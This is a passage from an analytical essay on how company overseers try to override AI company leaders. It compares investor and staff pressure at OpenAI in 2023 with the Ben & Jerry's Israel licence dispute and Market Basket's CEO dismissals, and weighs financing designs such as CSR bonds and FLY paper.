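The need for future investment also puts pressure on an overseer. A company that builds advanced AI needs more money than donors will give, so it turns to investors and soon has to raise more. Investors can refuse if the overseer has shown that it will sacrifice their returns, and may instead fund a competitor with no such overseer. The overseer can keep all its formal powers even when using them would lose the company funding it can't do without.

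OpenAI's history fits this argument. It first relied on donations, then turned to investors with capped returns, and later argued that both together could not cover the cost of developing AGI.

Structures of this kind have lasted in other industries. *Amoral Drift* cites research on companies owned by charitable foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States. These companies tend to be fairly profitable, and scholars say they are better able to resist short-term profit motives or keep to a mission. Hart and Zingales cite the foundation behind the Danish brewer Carlsberg. But an established brewer can pay for much of its growth from sales, while OpenAI needed outside money to compete.

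The pressure also varies over time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 stock-market listing and an accompanying private share sale. A company keeps the money it raises when investors later trade its shares, so an overseer might have more freedom just after a company raises capital than just before. That freedom may be brief. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

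The superstakeholder argument assumed private companies with few shareholders, so the listing makes part of it out of date. But suppliers still hold equity. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026. Google bought about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request from it. Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the founders keep their narrow majority of general votes after the listing, so a hostile bidder could not win control without them. Pressure from Anthropic's staff and suppliers therefore remains a more plausible threat to an override than a takeover is.

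### Shares that depend on safety

If equity gives staff a motive to resist, a company could change what the equity rewards. *Amoral Drift* considers performance share units, which typically give employees a variable number of shares after three years. An AI company could hand out more shares if it met safety targets and fewer if it had accidents.

According to the chapter, it is doubtful that anyone could measure safety well enough, and whoever did the measuring would have great influence over employees' pay. A board committed to safety might measure it fairly, but the scheme has to work even if the board's commitment weakens. The chapter therefore presents an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the better choice. It also cites research that found companies set executives' environmental and social targets at levels the executives nearly always reach.

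Timing is another difficulty. A company can detect biased outputs or copyright violations within three years, but a researcher whose work contributes to a disaster decades later will have received their shares long before then. Few recruits would accept shares that took decades to vest.

Even a well-measured award might not make staff accept an override, because it changes the number of shares they receive, not the share price. For example, an employee might expect 1,000 shares at $100 each, or $100,000. If an override earns a 20% safety bonus but lowers the share price by 30%, the employee ends up with 1,200 shares at $70 each, or $84,000. Penalties for accidents would also give employees a reason to conceal them.

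### Debt that rewards a social commitment

A company could instead pay staff and suppliers in cash and raise money from people who care about its mission. *Corporate Finance for Social Good* (Lund, 2021) proposes corporate social responsibility bonds, which a company does not have to repay if it takes an agreed action for the public good.

Lund's example is a coal-fired power company that could install scrubbers to reduce air pollution. The scrubbers would cost $150 million and bring in $70 million through a better reputation and more productive employees, leaving a loss of $80 million. Managers would not volunteer for that loss, however much freedom the law gave them to consider the environment. But if supporters bought $80 million of bonds, the company could keep the money if it installed the scrubbers, and would otherwise have to return it with penalty interest.

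*Amoral Drift* argues that the bonds could benefit an AI company in two ways. The company could replace some equity pay with cash from the bonds, so there would be fewer superstakeholders. Those who remained would also know that abandoning the mission would trigger repayment and reduce profits.

The main doubt raised in the chapter is whether enough people would buy the bonds. Lund puts American charitable giving at roughly $300 billion a year. OpenAI's equity pay in 2025 came to about $6 billion, so replacing one year of it would take about 2% of a year's giving, before paying for any computing power. The condition would also be harder to write for an AI company than for a power station, because anyone can check whether a station has scrubbers, but people will disagree about whether a company has remained committed to safety.

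The law professors Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean designed the other proposal, flexible low-yield debt, or FLY paper. In *Creative Financing for Social Enterprise*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, they describe long-term debt that pays investors less interest than they could get elsewhere but lets them convert it into shares on favourable terms if the founder sells out.

An invented example shows how this discourages a sale. A company has 10 million shares, owned by its founders and staff, and has borrowed $50 million through FLY paper. If the founders sell their shares, the lenders may convert the debt into 10 million new shares at $5 each. A buyer offers $400 million for the whole company.

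| | With ordinary debt | With FLY paper |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | $50 million | $200 million |
| Founders and staff receive | $350 million | $200 million |
| Value of each share | $35 | $20 |

Selling out leaves the founders and staff with $150 million less. Employees who own a fifth of the original shares get $40 million instead of $70 million, so they also have a reason to hesitate.

The same $150 million goes to the lenders, who make more if the founder abandons the mission than if it continues. NYSSTLC's *Flexible Low Yield Paper for Financing Social Enterprises*, a summary of the original proposal, notes that after conversion the lenders could focus solely on maximising their return. The mission then depends on lenders not wanting the founder to make a sale that would enrich them.

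The choice of trigger matters even more for an override. *Amoral Drift* describes FLY paper as converting when founders abandon the mission, but in Brakman Reiser and Dean's basic version it converts only when the founder sells shares. They acknowledge that this trigger does not stop gradual drift, though a contract could list others, such as excessive pay for the founder. Altman's reinstatement in November 2023 involved no sale of a founder's shares, so the basic version would have had no effect. A contract could name a more relevant event, such as the departure of most directors within a year of an override, but that would also penalise a company that had good reason to replace its directors.

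FLY paper has remained mostly theoretical. Impact Entrepreneur's *Why Impact Finance Innovation Struggles to Scale* attributes this to its complexity, investors' unfamiliarity with it, and negotiating costs that can exceed what a small deal is worth. A large AI company could afford the lawyers, but it would still need lenders willing to accept low interest on a very large sum. *Amoral Drift* notes that employees and investors who are sceptical of AI's dangers can also choose a competitor with fewer conditions. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes Tallarita making a similar point about governance as a whole. He warns that even the most creative innovations cannot replace public regulation of catastrophic risks in the long term.

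### What OpenAI's staff did with their equity

The superstakeholder view is more convincing about who held power than about why people acted as they did. Employees and Microsoft plainly could have ruined OpenAI, but *Amoral Drift* says it "can only speculate" about why events unfolded as they did. It suggests that the directors were too far from daily operations to sense how employees and Microsoft would react. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly, which supports the idea that the directors misjudged the reaction. But he was the company's chief scientist and worked among them, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

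Sutskever's vote to remove Altman also does not fit easily with the idea that equity determines which side people take. Estimates of what it would cost Microsoft to pay for OpenAI employees' equity imply that his vested shares were worth about $4 billion, although he may not have realised that his vote would endanger the company. Three senior researchers resigned on the day of the dismissal, two days before Microsoft announced any jobs. They may have been confident of finding work elsewhere, but nobody had yet promised to replace any shares they stood to lose.

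Employees who resign over safety and give up unvested shares are even harder for this view to explain, because their equity should have kept them at the company. The view can allow for some of them, since a revolt needs most of the staff but not everyone. Their departure might even make it harder for the board to override the company's leader next time, if the people most concerned about safety leave first and those who stay care more about the company's value. But if both staying to resist the board and leaving on principle count as support for the view, it is hard to say what would count against it.

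A better test would compare employees of the same company who had different amounts at stake. If money was decisive, those with large holdings should have been more willing to sign the November 2023 letter than recent recruits with few shares or none. More than 90% of the staff signed, so the number of signatures cannot settle this.

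## The view that overseers who answer to nobody bring the backlash on themselves

Employees and suppliers can go years without using their power to ruin a company, so a full explanation of a reversal has to include what provoked them. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter blame the self-appointed overseers they call mission guardians.

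A company that installs mission guardians assumes that directors chosen by investors will not protect the public and that the guardians will. Fried and Reiter doubt that the guardians will, and describe them as "agents without principals". Investors can vote out ordinary directors and tie their pay to the share price, but they cannot replace mission guardians. Nor can anyone write a contract that pays people for benefiting humanity, because the goal is too open-ended to measure.

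Most critics conclude that overseers who answer to nobody will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with equity will wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept this but add that answering to nobody also lets overseers do too much. They may take up a personal cause or misjudge their own power, and nobody can stop them in time. Fried and Reiter call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which the overseers harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Harm to investors alone would not count as failure, since the company appointed the overseers to give up some profit for the mission. Fried and Reiter find double trouble at OpenAI and at Ben & Jerry's, which they examine in most detail.

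### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to sell ice cream and support progressive causes. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and the following year the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with a board it did not control.

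The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. Nine independent directors held the rest, elected their own successors, and could lose their seats only at the request of a majority of their own group. The agreement divided the company's affairs as follows:

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
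| Finances and daily operations | Unilever, through the chief executive |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| Use of the brand, including licences | The board could block the chief executive |
| Charitable giving | The board |

The board could therefore forbid some uses of the brand, but every employee reported to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen.

This arrangement lasted about two decades without an open fight. According to a legal complaint the board filed much later, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If their account is right, the board overrode the chief executive and its decision stood, which became widely known only because the two sides later went to court. But the directors also considered suing Unilever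 more than once.

### The decision on the Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, and he sold it in Israel and the territories it has occupied since 1967. Around 2014, campaigners began pressing the company's board to end sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements.

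That October, Ben & Jerry's and Zinger amended the licence to cover only the State of Israel, but he kept selling in the territories. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. They argue that, for the same reason, Ben & Jerry's could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel altogether.

On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It added that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had ordered that sentence against the wishes of the board, which had made the decision but did not control the company's website. The directors told NBC News that the sentence did not reflect their position, and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

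Fried and Reiter believe the directors went beyond their powers. The company's articles call its social mission "nonpartisan", its listed priorities were matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and in 2000 the company had agreed to help Unilever sell ice cream in Israel. But the agreement also let the board block any licensing that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the integrity of the brand, and the directors had made that judgement in May 2021. The parties settled before a court decided the question. Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to the dispute.

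The backlash fell mainly on Unilever. More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the states' total sales at almost $1 billion. Zinger sued in the United States, customers brought two class actions in Israel, and the Israeli competition regulator opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into struggling companies to change how they are run, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

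Estimates of what the decision cost shareholders are much less certain. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period, while Gioino gives $20 billion to $26 billion over several months. But investors had other reasons to be unhappy besides ice cream. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and Fried and Reiter cite a report whose headline attributes a 6% fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention Jope's departure, which he announced in September 2022. A Reuters headline in their notes connects it with Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy a consumer health business.

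### How the owner undid the decision

In June 2022, six months before Zinger's licence was due to expire, Unilever settled with him. The settlement gave him everything he needed to run the business permanently, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. The directors' decision to end his licence never took effect, because he became an owner before it expired.

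The board sued Unilever in July 2022, arguing that the transfer had taken away its control of the brand. The settlement that December left the transfer in place. In return, Unilever promised $5 million over two years for human rights and humanitarian groups. Mittal would choose the groups, and Unilever could reject them on reasonable grounds. Unilever also promised to buy from Palestinian almond growers, and a later amendment set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

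That settlement led to further disputes. Unilever refused to fund the first two groups Mittal chose because they supported boycotting Israel, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable in March 2024. In November 2024 the board sued again. It accused Unilever of withholding money, blocking statements about Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board, and later of suppressing criticism of President Trump and removing a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and said the trustees had resisted basic oversight.

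By then Unilever was preparing to leave the ice-cream business. In December 2025 it finished spinning off its ice-cream brands into a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever did this partly to escape the Ben & Jerry's directors.

Magnum acted against the directors at once. It changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws so that independent directors could serve only nine years, including years already served. This immediately made Mittal and two others ineligible. Magnum also required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead. By late January 2026, the board consisted of the owner's two appointees.

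The former directors challenged these changes in their existing lawsuit. On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still contest the new eligibility rules and the missed payments, so the court has not yet decided whether the term limit was lawful. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

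Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen says the company appointed them improperly to weaken the social mission. A company spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement. The new directors have worked in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Magnum has thus kept a board with credentials that suit the social mission, but none of its members took part in the 2021 decision.

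The old foundation says it will suspend its work on 31 December 2026 unless a court restores its funding (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, Vermont Business Magazine, 2026). Magnum told Harvey that it remains "firmly committed" to paying (*Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Magnum alleges that Mittal was abusive and discriminatory as chair (*Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, Claims Journal, 2026).

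### How Ben & Jerry's differs from OpenAI

Unilever could reverse the Ben & Jerry's decision by handing the Israeli business to Zinger itself, so it did not need staff to threaten to resign, and they played almost no part. No investor could do anything similar at OpenAI, because the nonprofit's directors controlled the whole company on paper. They gave way because employees were ready to leave. The Ben & Jerry's decision might have stood if a contract had forbidden Unilever to transfer any part of the brand without the Ben & Jerry's board's consent.

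The grounds for the two decisions also differ. Ben & Jerry's directors made a political and ethical judgement about Israeli settlements, and no test can settle disagreements about that. A safety override usually rests on a prediction of harm, and evidence can sometimes persuade people who doubt it. Safety was also central to OpenAI's mission from the beginning, while few people would expect an ice-cream maker to take a position on the West Bank. The hostility Ben & Jerry's met may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react to a well-supported warning about a dangerous product.

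It is also debatable whether the Ben & Jerry's directors answered to nobody, since their owner removed them by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026 before Castel's ruling, reply that the change may be illegal and that everyone, including Unilever, treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. If independent directors cannot sue in the company's name to defend the board's powers, they depend heavily on the owner's restraint. The case may be as much an example of overseers having weak legal protection as of their having too much freedom.

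### Whether the decisions really backfired

Whether the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Zinger would presumably have renewed his licence in 2022 and continued to sell ice cream. The directors' decision turned a renewable licence into permanent ownership, which was a setback for them, but it did not save sales that would otherwise have ended. They also obtained money for Palestinian farmers, at least on paper. Fried and Reiter concede in a footnote that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

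The danger of harm to OpenAI's investors passed, as Thrive Capital's purchase of employees' shares three months later showed. As evidence of harm to the mission, Fried and Reiter point out that Altman stayed while most of the directors and the researchers who cared most about safety left, including Sutskever and Murati. Murati is a doubtful example, since her complaints were about management and she had wanted Altman back. The departure of three directors who wanted to supervise Altman more closely is better evidence. But Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and might have left anyway.

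A defender of the overseers could also say that the resistance did the damage. The sales would have stopped if Unilever had let the licence expire, and nobody would have discussed OpenAI's collapse if its staff had accepted a new chief executive. Blaming overseers for everything their opponents do in response makes every defeated override count as a mistake simply because it was defeated.

Fried and Reiter call the backlash against Ben & Jerry's predictable, and they have a strong case on that point because dozens of states had already passed laws against such boycotts. OpenAI's directors had less warning. But an overseer who ignores a foreseeable backlash has failed to prepare, and directors whom investors can dismiss can make the same mistake.

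There is little evidence that ordinary boards do better. Fried and Reiter doubt that the crises at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at stake. Yet Market Basket's directors answered to the family that owned the chain, and they still provoked a revolt when they dismissed a chief executive. Fried and Reiter studied only three companies, and they do not claim that mission guardians will always fail. Ben & Jerry's had them for 21 years before its public breakdown, and OpenAI had them for four. Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose the arrangement deliberately, while OpenAI inherited its version from its origins as a nonprofit.

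### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are calmer

Two large companies have self-appointed overseers and have avoided this kind of conflict. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and can choose its entire board. The trustees pick their own successors, but their duty is to raise money for a school and its pupils, so they would breach it if they let Hershey sacrifice profit for another cause.

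In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the drug maker Novo Nordisk. One of the foundation's aims is to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, which it largely achieves by keeping control. It needs steady dividends for its other aims, which are to support medical research, hospital work on diabetes in Denmark, and scientific and humanitarian causes.

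At both companies the overseer and the investors want the business to make money. They can disagree about how, but the overseer has no reason to abandon a profitable product for the sake of the world. Fried and Reiter use the comparison to warn OpenAI's investors not to take comfort from Hershey's record. The comparison also shows that freedom from investors does not by itself produce a backlash, since the people who control Hershey and Novo Nordisk have it too. Conflict arises when the mission sometimes requires the company to give up money, and a safety overseer exists for those occasions. Some companies, such as the clothing company Patagonia, avoid the conflict by having no outside investors, but an AI developer that needs billions of dollars cannot easily do the same.

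### What accountability to investors would cost

Fried and Reiter prefer overseers whom investors can remove in an extreme case, as a clause at Anthropic allows. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to "back off" if investors really dislike their plans.

Critics can answer that this defeats the purpose. A company appoints a safety overseer because it does not trust investors to give up profit when the public is in danger. An overseer that must avoid angering investors may stop only what they would have stopped themselves. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a removal clause makes guardians more likely to do too little. But they doubt that a large majority of investors would remove guardians when humanity was actually at risk, partly because of the public criticism that would follow.

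This reply depends on investors recognising the danger in time. In a difficult case, the overseer may see a serious risk where investors see an expensive delay, and respectable experts may support either view. Investors are also likely to notice that competitors are continuing. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, others will rush to take up the profitable projects those companies abandon. They also say they do not know whether fully protected guardians at OpenAI are good for society. Their argument is therefore more useful for deciding whether to invest than for deciding how to prevent a disaster.

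### The case for a revolt as a correction

People who think overseers need a check, but do not trust investors to provide it, might look to the staff. They could make the stronger claim that a revolt like the one at OpenAI can rightly correct a mistaken board. Employees see the chief executive's work every day, while outside directors may meet a few times a year and rely on what a few executives tell them. If courts defer to the directors and the directors choose their own successors, refusing to work may be the only peaceful way left to stop them from ruining a company by mistake.

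Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result in probability, can strengthen the argument. Suppose each person judges independently whether a leader should go and has a 55% chance of being right. A majority of five directors will then be right about 59% of the time, and a majority of 701 employees more than 99% of the time.

A check of this kind could have caught weaknesses in how OpenAI's board acted, including its hurried inquiry and its failure to hear Altman's side. Sutskever and Murati, the two executives who had supplied much of the case against him, joined the revolt.

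But the theorem assumes that people judge independently, and employees who watch their colleagues sign do not. If a shared financial interest or a one-sided account lowers each employee's chance of being right to 45%, the theorem implies that the majority of 701 employees will be wrong more than 99% of the time. Sutskever's change of mind is also weak support, because he said he signed to save the company, not that his accusations had been false.

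Most of OpenAI's employees were also poorly placed to judge the board's complaint, which was about what Altman had told the directors. They had not heard those conversations, and the directors could have shared examples but did not. The staff could judge whether Altman was a good leader to work for, and that was in effect what they voted on.

The most serious difficulty is that employees do not bear all the consequences of a board's decision. If a board wrongly dismisses a good chief executive, employees lose money and perhaps their jobs, so they have good reason to correct the error. If it rightly stops a product that would have hurt outsiders, employees may lose just as much, and those outsiders have no part in the revolt. A threat to resign is equally effective in both cases, so it protects the company from a careless board much better than it protects the public from the company's own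 carelessness.

Staff could reduce this problem by first demanding the board's evidence, then demanding its resignation only if the evidence was poor. OpenAI's employees complained that the board hadn't provided evidence, but they demanded Altman's return without waiting for it.

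## The view that preparation decides the outcome, tested at Market Basket

A third view is that OpenAI's board lost because it handled Sam Altman's removal poorly. The directors could lawfully remove him, but they acted without a convincing public explanation, a proper warning to Microsoft, a committed successor or a plan for keeping the staff.

Several people close to the events hold this view, at least in part. The law firm WilmerHale, Ilya Sutskever and Satya Nadella all criticised how the board carried out the removal, and Emmett Shear wrote on becoming interim chief executive that the board had handled the process and its communications very badly. These criticisms concern the board's conduct and don't establish that a better-prepared board would have got a different result, which the explanation also requires.

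OpenAI's board removed Altman only once, so its history cannot show whether preparation decides the outcome. Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, offers a rough test. Its directors dismissed the same chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014 and again in 2025. He returned within about two months the first time, but the second dismissal has stood. Both disputes concerned his accountability to the board and the other owners, not safety, and the workers did not hold the kind of equity that technology companies give their staff. The comparison can therefore show how preparation affects a revolt, but not how staff respond to a warning of danger.

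### The revolt of 2014

When the trouble began, Market Basket had 71 stores, 25,000 non-union employees and $4.6 billion in annual revenue, according to the business-school case study *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015). Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the company. After years of litigation, a court had awarded 50.5% of it to the branch led by Demoulas's cousin, Arthur S. Demoulas.

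Laster (2026), the Delaware judge who ruled on the later dismissal, gives the fullest account of both in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*. Demoulas ran the business well but saw little need for a board, and told the directors in 2012 that the company had only one boss. In June 2014 a relative who had usually supported him switched sides, which gave his cousin's branch of the family control of the board. The board then dismissed him for failing to give the directors information or meet them when they asked.

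PBS traces the revolt to a poorly attended walkout in mid-July by about a dozen senior managers at headquarters. The board had installed two outsiders as joint chief executives, and they threatened to dismiss employees who skipped work. They fired eight of the organisers, PBS reported, but a second rally followed three days later. Guilmet (2014) put attendance at a 25 July rally at more than 10,000 workers.

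A company of this size could stop quickly because it depended heavily on a small number of people. Ton and colleagues counted about 200 employees at headquarters, about 22 buyers and 68 drivers, who moved most of the stores' goods from the company's own warehouses. Once warehouse workers and drivers refused to deliver fresh produce, as Boston 25 News recounts, store staff had little to sell, whether or not they had joined the protest. Many suppliers also stopped filling orders, and customers boycotted the stores.

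This makes it hard to say how many people were on strike. Waging Nonviolence's *Non-union Market Basket workers bring a complicated victory for labor* (2014) describes all 25,000 as effectively striking, while PBS wrote of thousands. About 70% of store employees worked part-time, and some did not choose to stop working. Justin Prince, a part-timer in New Hampshire, told the Concord Monitor (2025) that the company had laid him off during the turmoil.

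The financial damage is clearer. Waging Nonviolence reports an estimated loss of $10 million a day, compared with normal average sales of about $12.6 million a day. Over six weeks, that loss comes to $420 million, close to the $400 million slump mentioned in a New Hampshire Public Radio interview (2015). Laster found that the losses nearly bankrupted the company.

Demoulas had offered in July to buy out his cousins. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire pressed for a settlement, and in late August he and his three sisters agreed to pay $1.6 billion. He returned at once. The revolt put pressure on the cousins, but his side gained control of the board through the purchase.

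Laster concluded that Demoulas had led the walkout while keeping his involvement deniable. Before his dismissal, Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side fired him. Demoulas denies any part in the walkout. If Laster is right, the chief executive had prepared for his 2014 dismissal better than the directors had.

The workers had a financial stake, but unlike OpenAI's employees they could not gain from a rise in the share price, because the family owned all the shares. The company paid bonuses and contributed between 15% and 20% of eligible employees' annual pay to a profit-sharing fund for retirement. In 2009 that meant about $40 million for 6,600 people, or roughly $6,000 each. Workers feared that new executives would cut their bonuses, according to NPR (2025). A staff revolt can therefore defeat a board even when no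 employee stands to become rich.

### How the 2025 board prepared

After the buyout, each of the three sisters owned 20.4% of the company, Demoulas owned 28.4%, and a family trust held the rest. The sisters could outvote him with their combined 61.2%, but for several years they left his supporters on the board and asked him for more information.

In 2019 the sisters began bringing in new directors one at a time, starting with Steven Collins, an investor. A year later one sister wrote to suggest that Demoulas attend the annual shareholders' meeting and tell the other owners about new stores, but Laster found that he ignored her. The sisters elected Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer, in 2021 and Michael Keyes, a property executive, in October 2023. The newcomers then held three of the five seats but did not act at once. In April 2024 they joined the other directors in approving a bonus and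 a raise for Demoulas.

Soon afterwards Hachigian listed the company's options, from doing nothing to replacing Demoulas immediately. He expected that replacing him would bring bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. It might also disrupt the stores, but he thought that risk would be greater if the board waited.

In August 2024 the board gave Demoulas a written list of five requests:

- He should provide annual and quarterly budgets.
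- He should seek approval before committing to any project above $10 million.
- He should bring other senior managers to board meetings.
- The company should not celebrate the walkout of 2014.
- He should help to find a qualified successor, who would not be one of his children.

Demoulas made no real progress on any of them. A media campaign celebrating 2014 began five days after the meeting. In November the directors learned, minutes before the public did, that the company had bought a site in Scarborough, Maine. In January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would dismiss him despite the company's strong results.

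The three newcomers began planning for Demoulas's removal. Hachigian asked a friend of one of the sisters whether he would serve as interim chief executive. He and Collins also asked a retired executive, who doubted it, whether the staff would walk out. Then in April two sources told them that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to be ready to choose sides. One source had something to gain, because his mother, one of the sisters, wanted him to be next in line.

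Around the same time, and without asking the board, Demoulas had the company pay employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for their support in 2014. Split equally among 30,000 employees, that would be $500 each. The three directors concluded that he was securing the staff's loyalty before a fight.

They hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and three public relations firms, which helped them draft letters and press statements. On 16 May 2025 they formed an executive committee that excluded Bill Shea, the last director friendly to Demoulas, because they expected Shea to warn him. On 28 May Hachigian and Collins delivered letters suspending Demoulas with pay while Quinn Emanuel investigated. The committee also suspended his top deputies, two of his children and his brother-in-law. The board immediately said that workers' pay, benefits and profit-sharing would not change.

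The directors did not have a successor. Two weeks later, nobody had taken over even temporarily and senior managers were running the company between them, according to *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025). The chief financial officer, Don Mulligan, became interim chief executive only in September.

### The walkout that did not happen

Demoulas fought the suspension in public. His spokesperson's firm set up a campaign that published the directors' and sisters' contact details, and some of them received death threats. On 1 August the Boston Globe printed an opinion piece calling for a boycott, which the campaign promoted. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to rally employees, until the company obtained a court order against them. The board had dismissed both by then, and GBH (2025) reported that Demoulas promised to get the decision reversed.

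The staff kept working. In June Hachigian told Chesto that weekly store sales were higher than a year earlier, that no store had been disrupted, and that the company had paid its June bonuses on time. The Salem News (2025) found a large new store in North Andover crowded just before Christmas, and put the 90-store chain's annual sales at $8 billion. Laster wrote in April 2026 that the company was performing well. Much of this evidence comes from the board, since Market Basket is private and has published no sales figures to compare with the losses of 2014, but empty shelves across 90 supermarkets would have been hard to hide.

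The stores stayed calm, but some of that calm may have come from intimidation. Two headquarters workers who supported Demoulas told Chesto that the office had become confusing and stressful, and one of them called it more hostile than in 2014. Both asked him not to name them because they feared for their jobs. A pro-Demoulas opinion piece by Pollard in *Market Basket at a Crossroads* quotes a 35-year employee who described a workplace "defined by fear, hostility, and a lack of direction".

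Quinn Emanuel interviewed directors and 24 current and former employees, and concluded in its 2 September report that Demoulas had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for a walkout and boycott if the board dismissed him. The inquiry was not independent, because the directors had first hired the firm to advise them on disputes with Demoulas, and it later represented them in court against him. His spokesperson called the investigation "a farcical cover for a hostile takeover", according to CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas*.

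By then the sisters had removed Shea. Mediation failed, and on 9 September the three remaining directors dismissed Demoulas. They asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm that they had acted validly.

### What the Delaware court decided

Laster ruled for the directors on 20 April 2026, after a three-day trial. By then nobody disputed that the board had the power to dismiss its chief executive. Demoulas had to prove his claim that the directors had used this power in bad faith, to serve his sisters rather than the company.

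The judge found that he had not. The directors had joined over five years, had tried to work with him, and had sometimes resisted the sisters' wish to move faster. They could legitimately consider the owners' concerns when a family conflict threatened the business. They could also act on rumours of a walkout without verifying them, because deciding how much to find out is a business judgement. Good results did not protect Demoulas, since a chief executive's job includes working with the board.

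Laster called one of Hachigian's changes to the minutes "questionable" and noted that the three directors had hired lawyers and publicists without proper authority, although the board later ratified the hiring. He left open whether removing Demoulas was wise, writing that "only time will tell whether their decisions turn out well."

The ruling also clarifies how much a board may keep secret. Some older Delaware cases suggested that directors must warn a chief executive who has the power to block a dismissal. Laster considered them overruled on that point. Directors may not deceive a colleague into attending a meeting, but they need not announce before a regular meeting that they intend to dismiss someone.

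*There’s Only One Boss*, by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that "good process is often outcome-determinative". That is a reasonable lesson about lawsuits, but it does not establish that good process prevents a revolt. The ruling came almost eleven months after the suspension, when the stores had long been trading normally. In practice, it ended Demoulas's hopes of returning through the courts. He decided not to appeal, and within a week of the ruling the board named Chuck Casassa, who had started as a teenage bagger in 1976, as president, the Concord Monitor (2026) reported.

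### Which preparations made a difference

Setting the two dismissals beside OpenAI's suggests that some preparations matter less than critics of its board assume.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Market Basket, 2014 | Market Basket, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason the board gave | Lack of candour, without examples | Refusal to inform or meet the board | Resistance to oversight and an alleged walkout plan |
| Immediate replacement | An interim chief who turned against the board | Two outsiders | None |
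| Leader's allies | Free to organise | Eight organisers fired after protests began | Suspended the same day |
| Majority owner | None, because a nonprofit was in control | Backed the board, then sold | Backed the board throughout |
| Result | Reversed within five days | Reversed in about two months | Still in force |

The 2014 board had a specific complaint and two people ready to take over, and it still lost. The 2025 board managed without a chief executive for three months. A committed successor may help, but these cases do not show that one is necessary or sufficient. Who runs the company afterward seems to matter more. In 2014 the replacements were strangers to a workforce that feared change, while in 2025 familiar managers stayed in charge.

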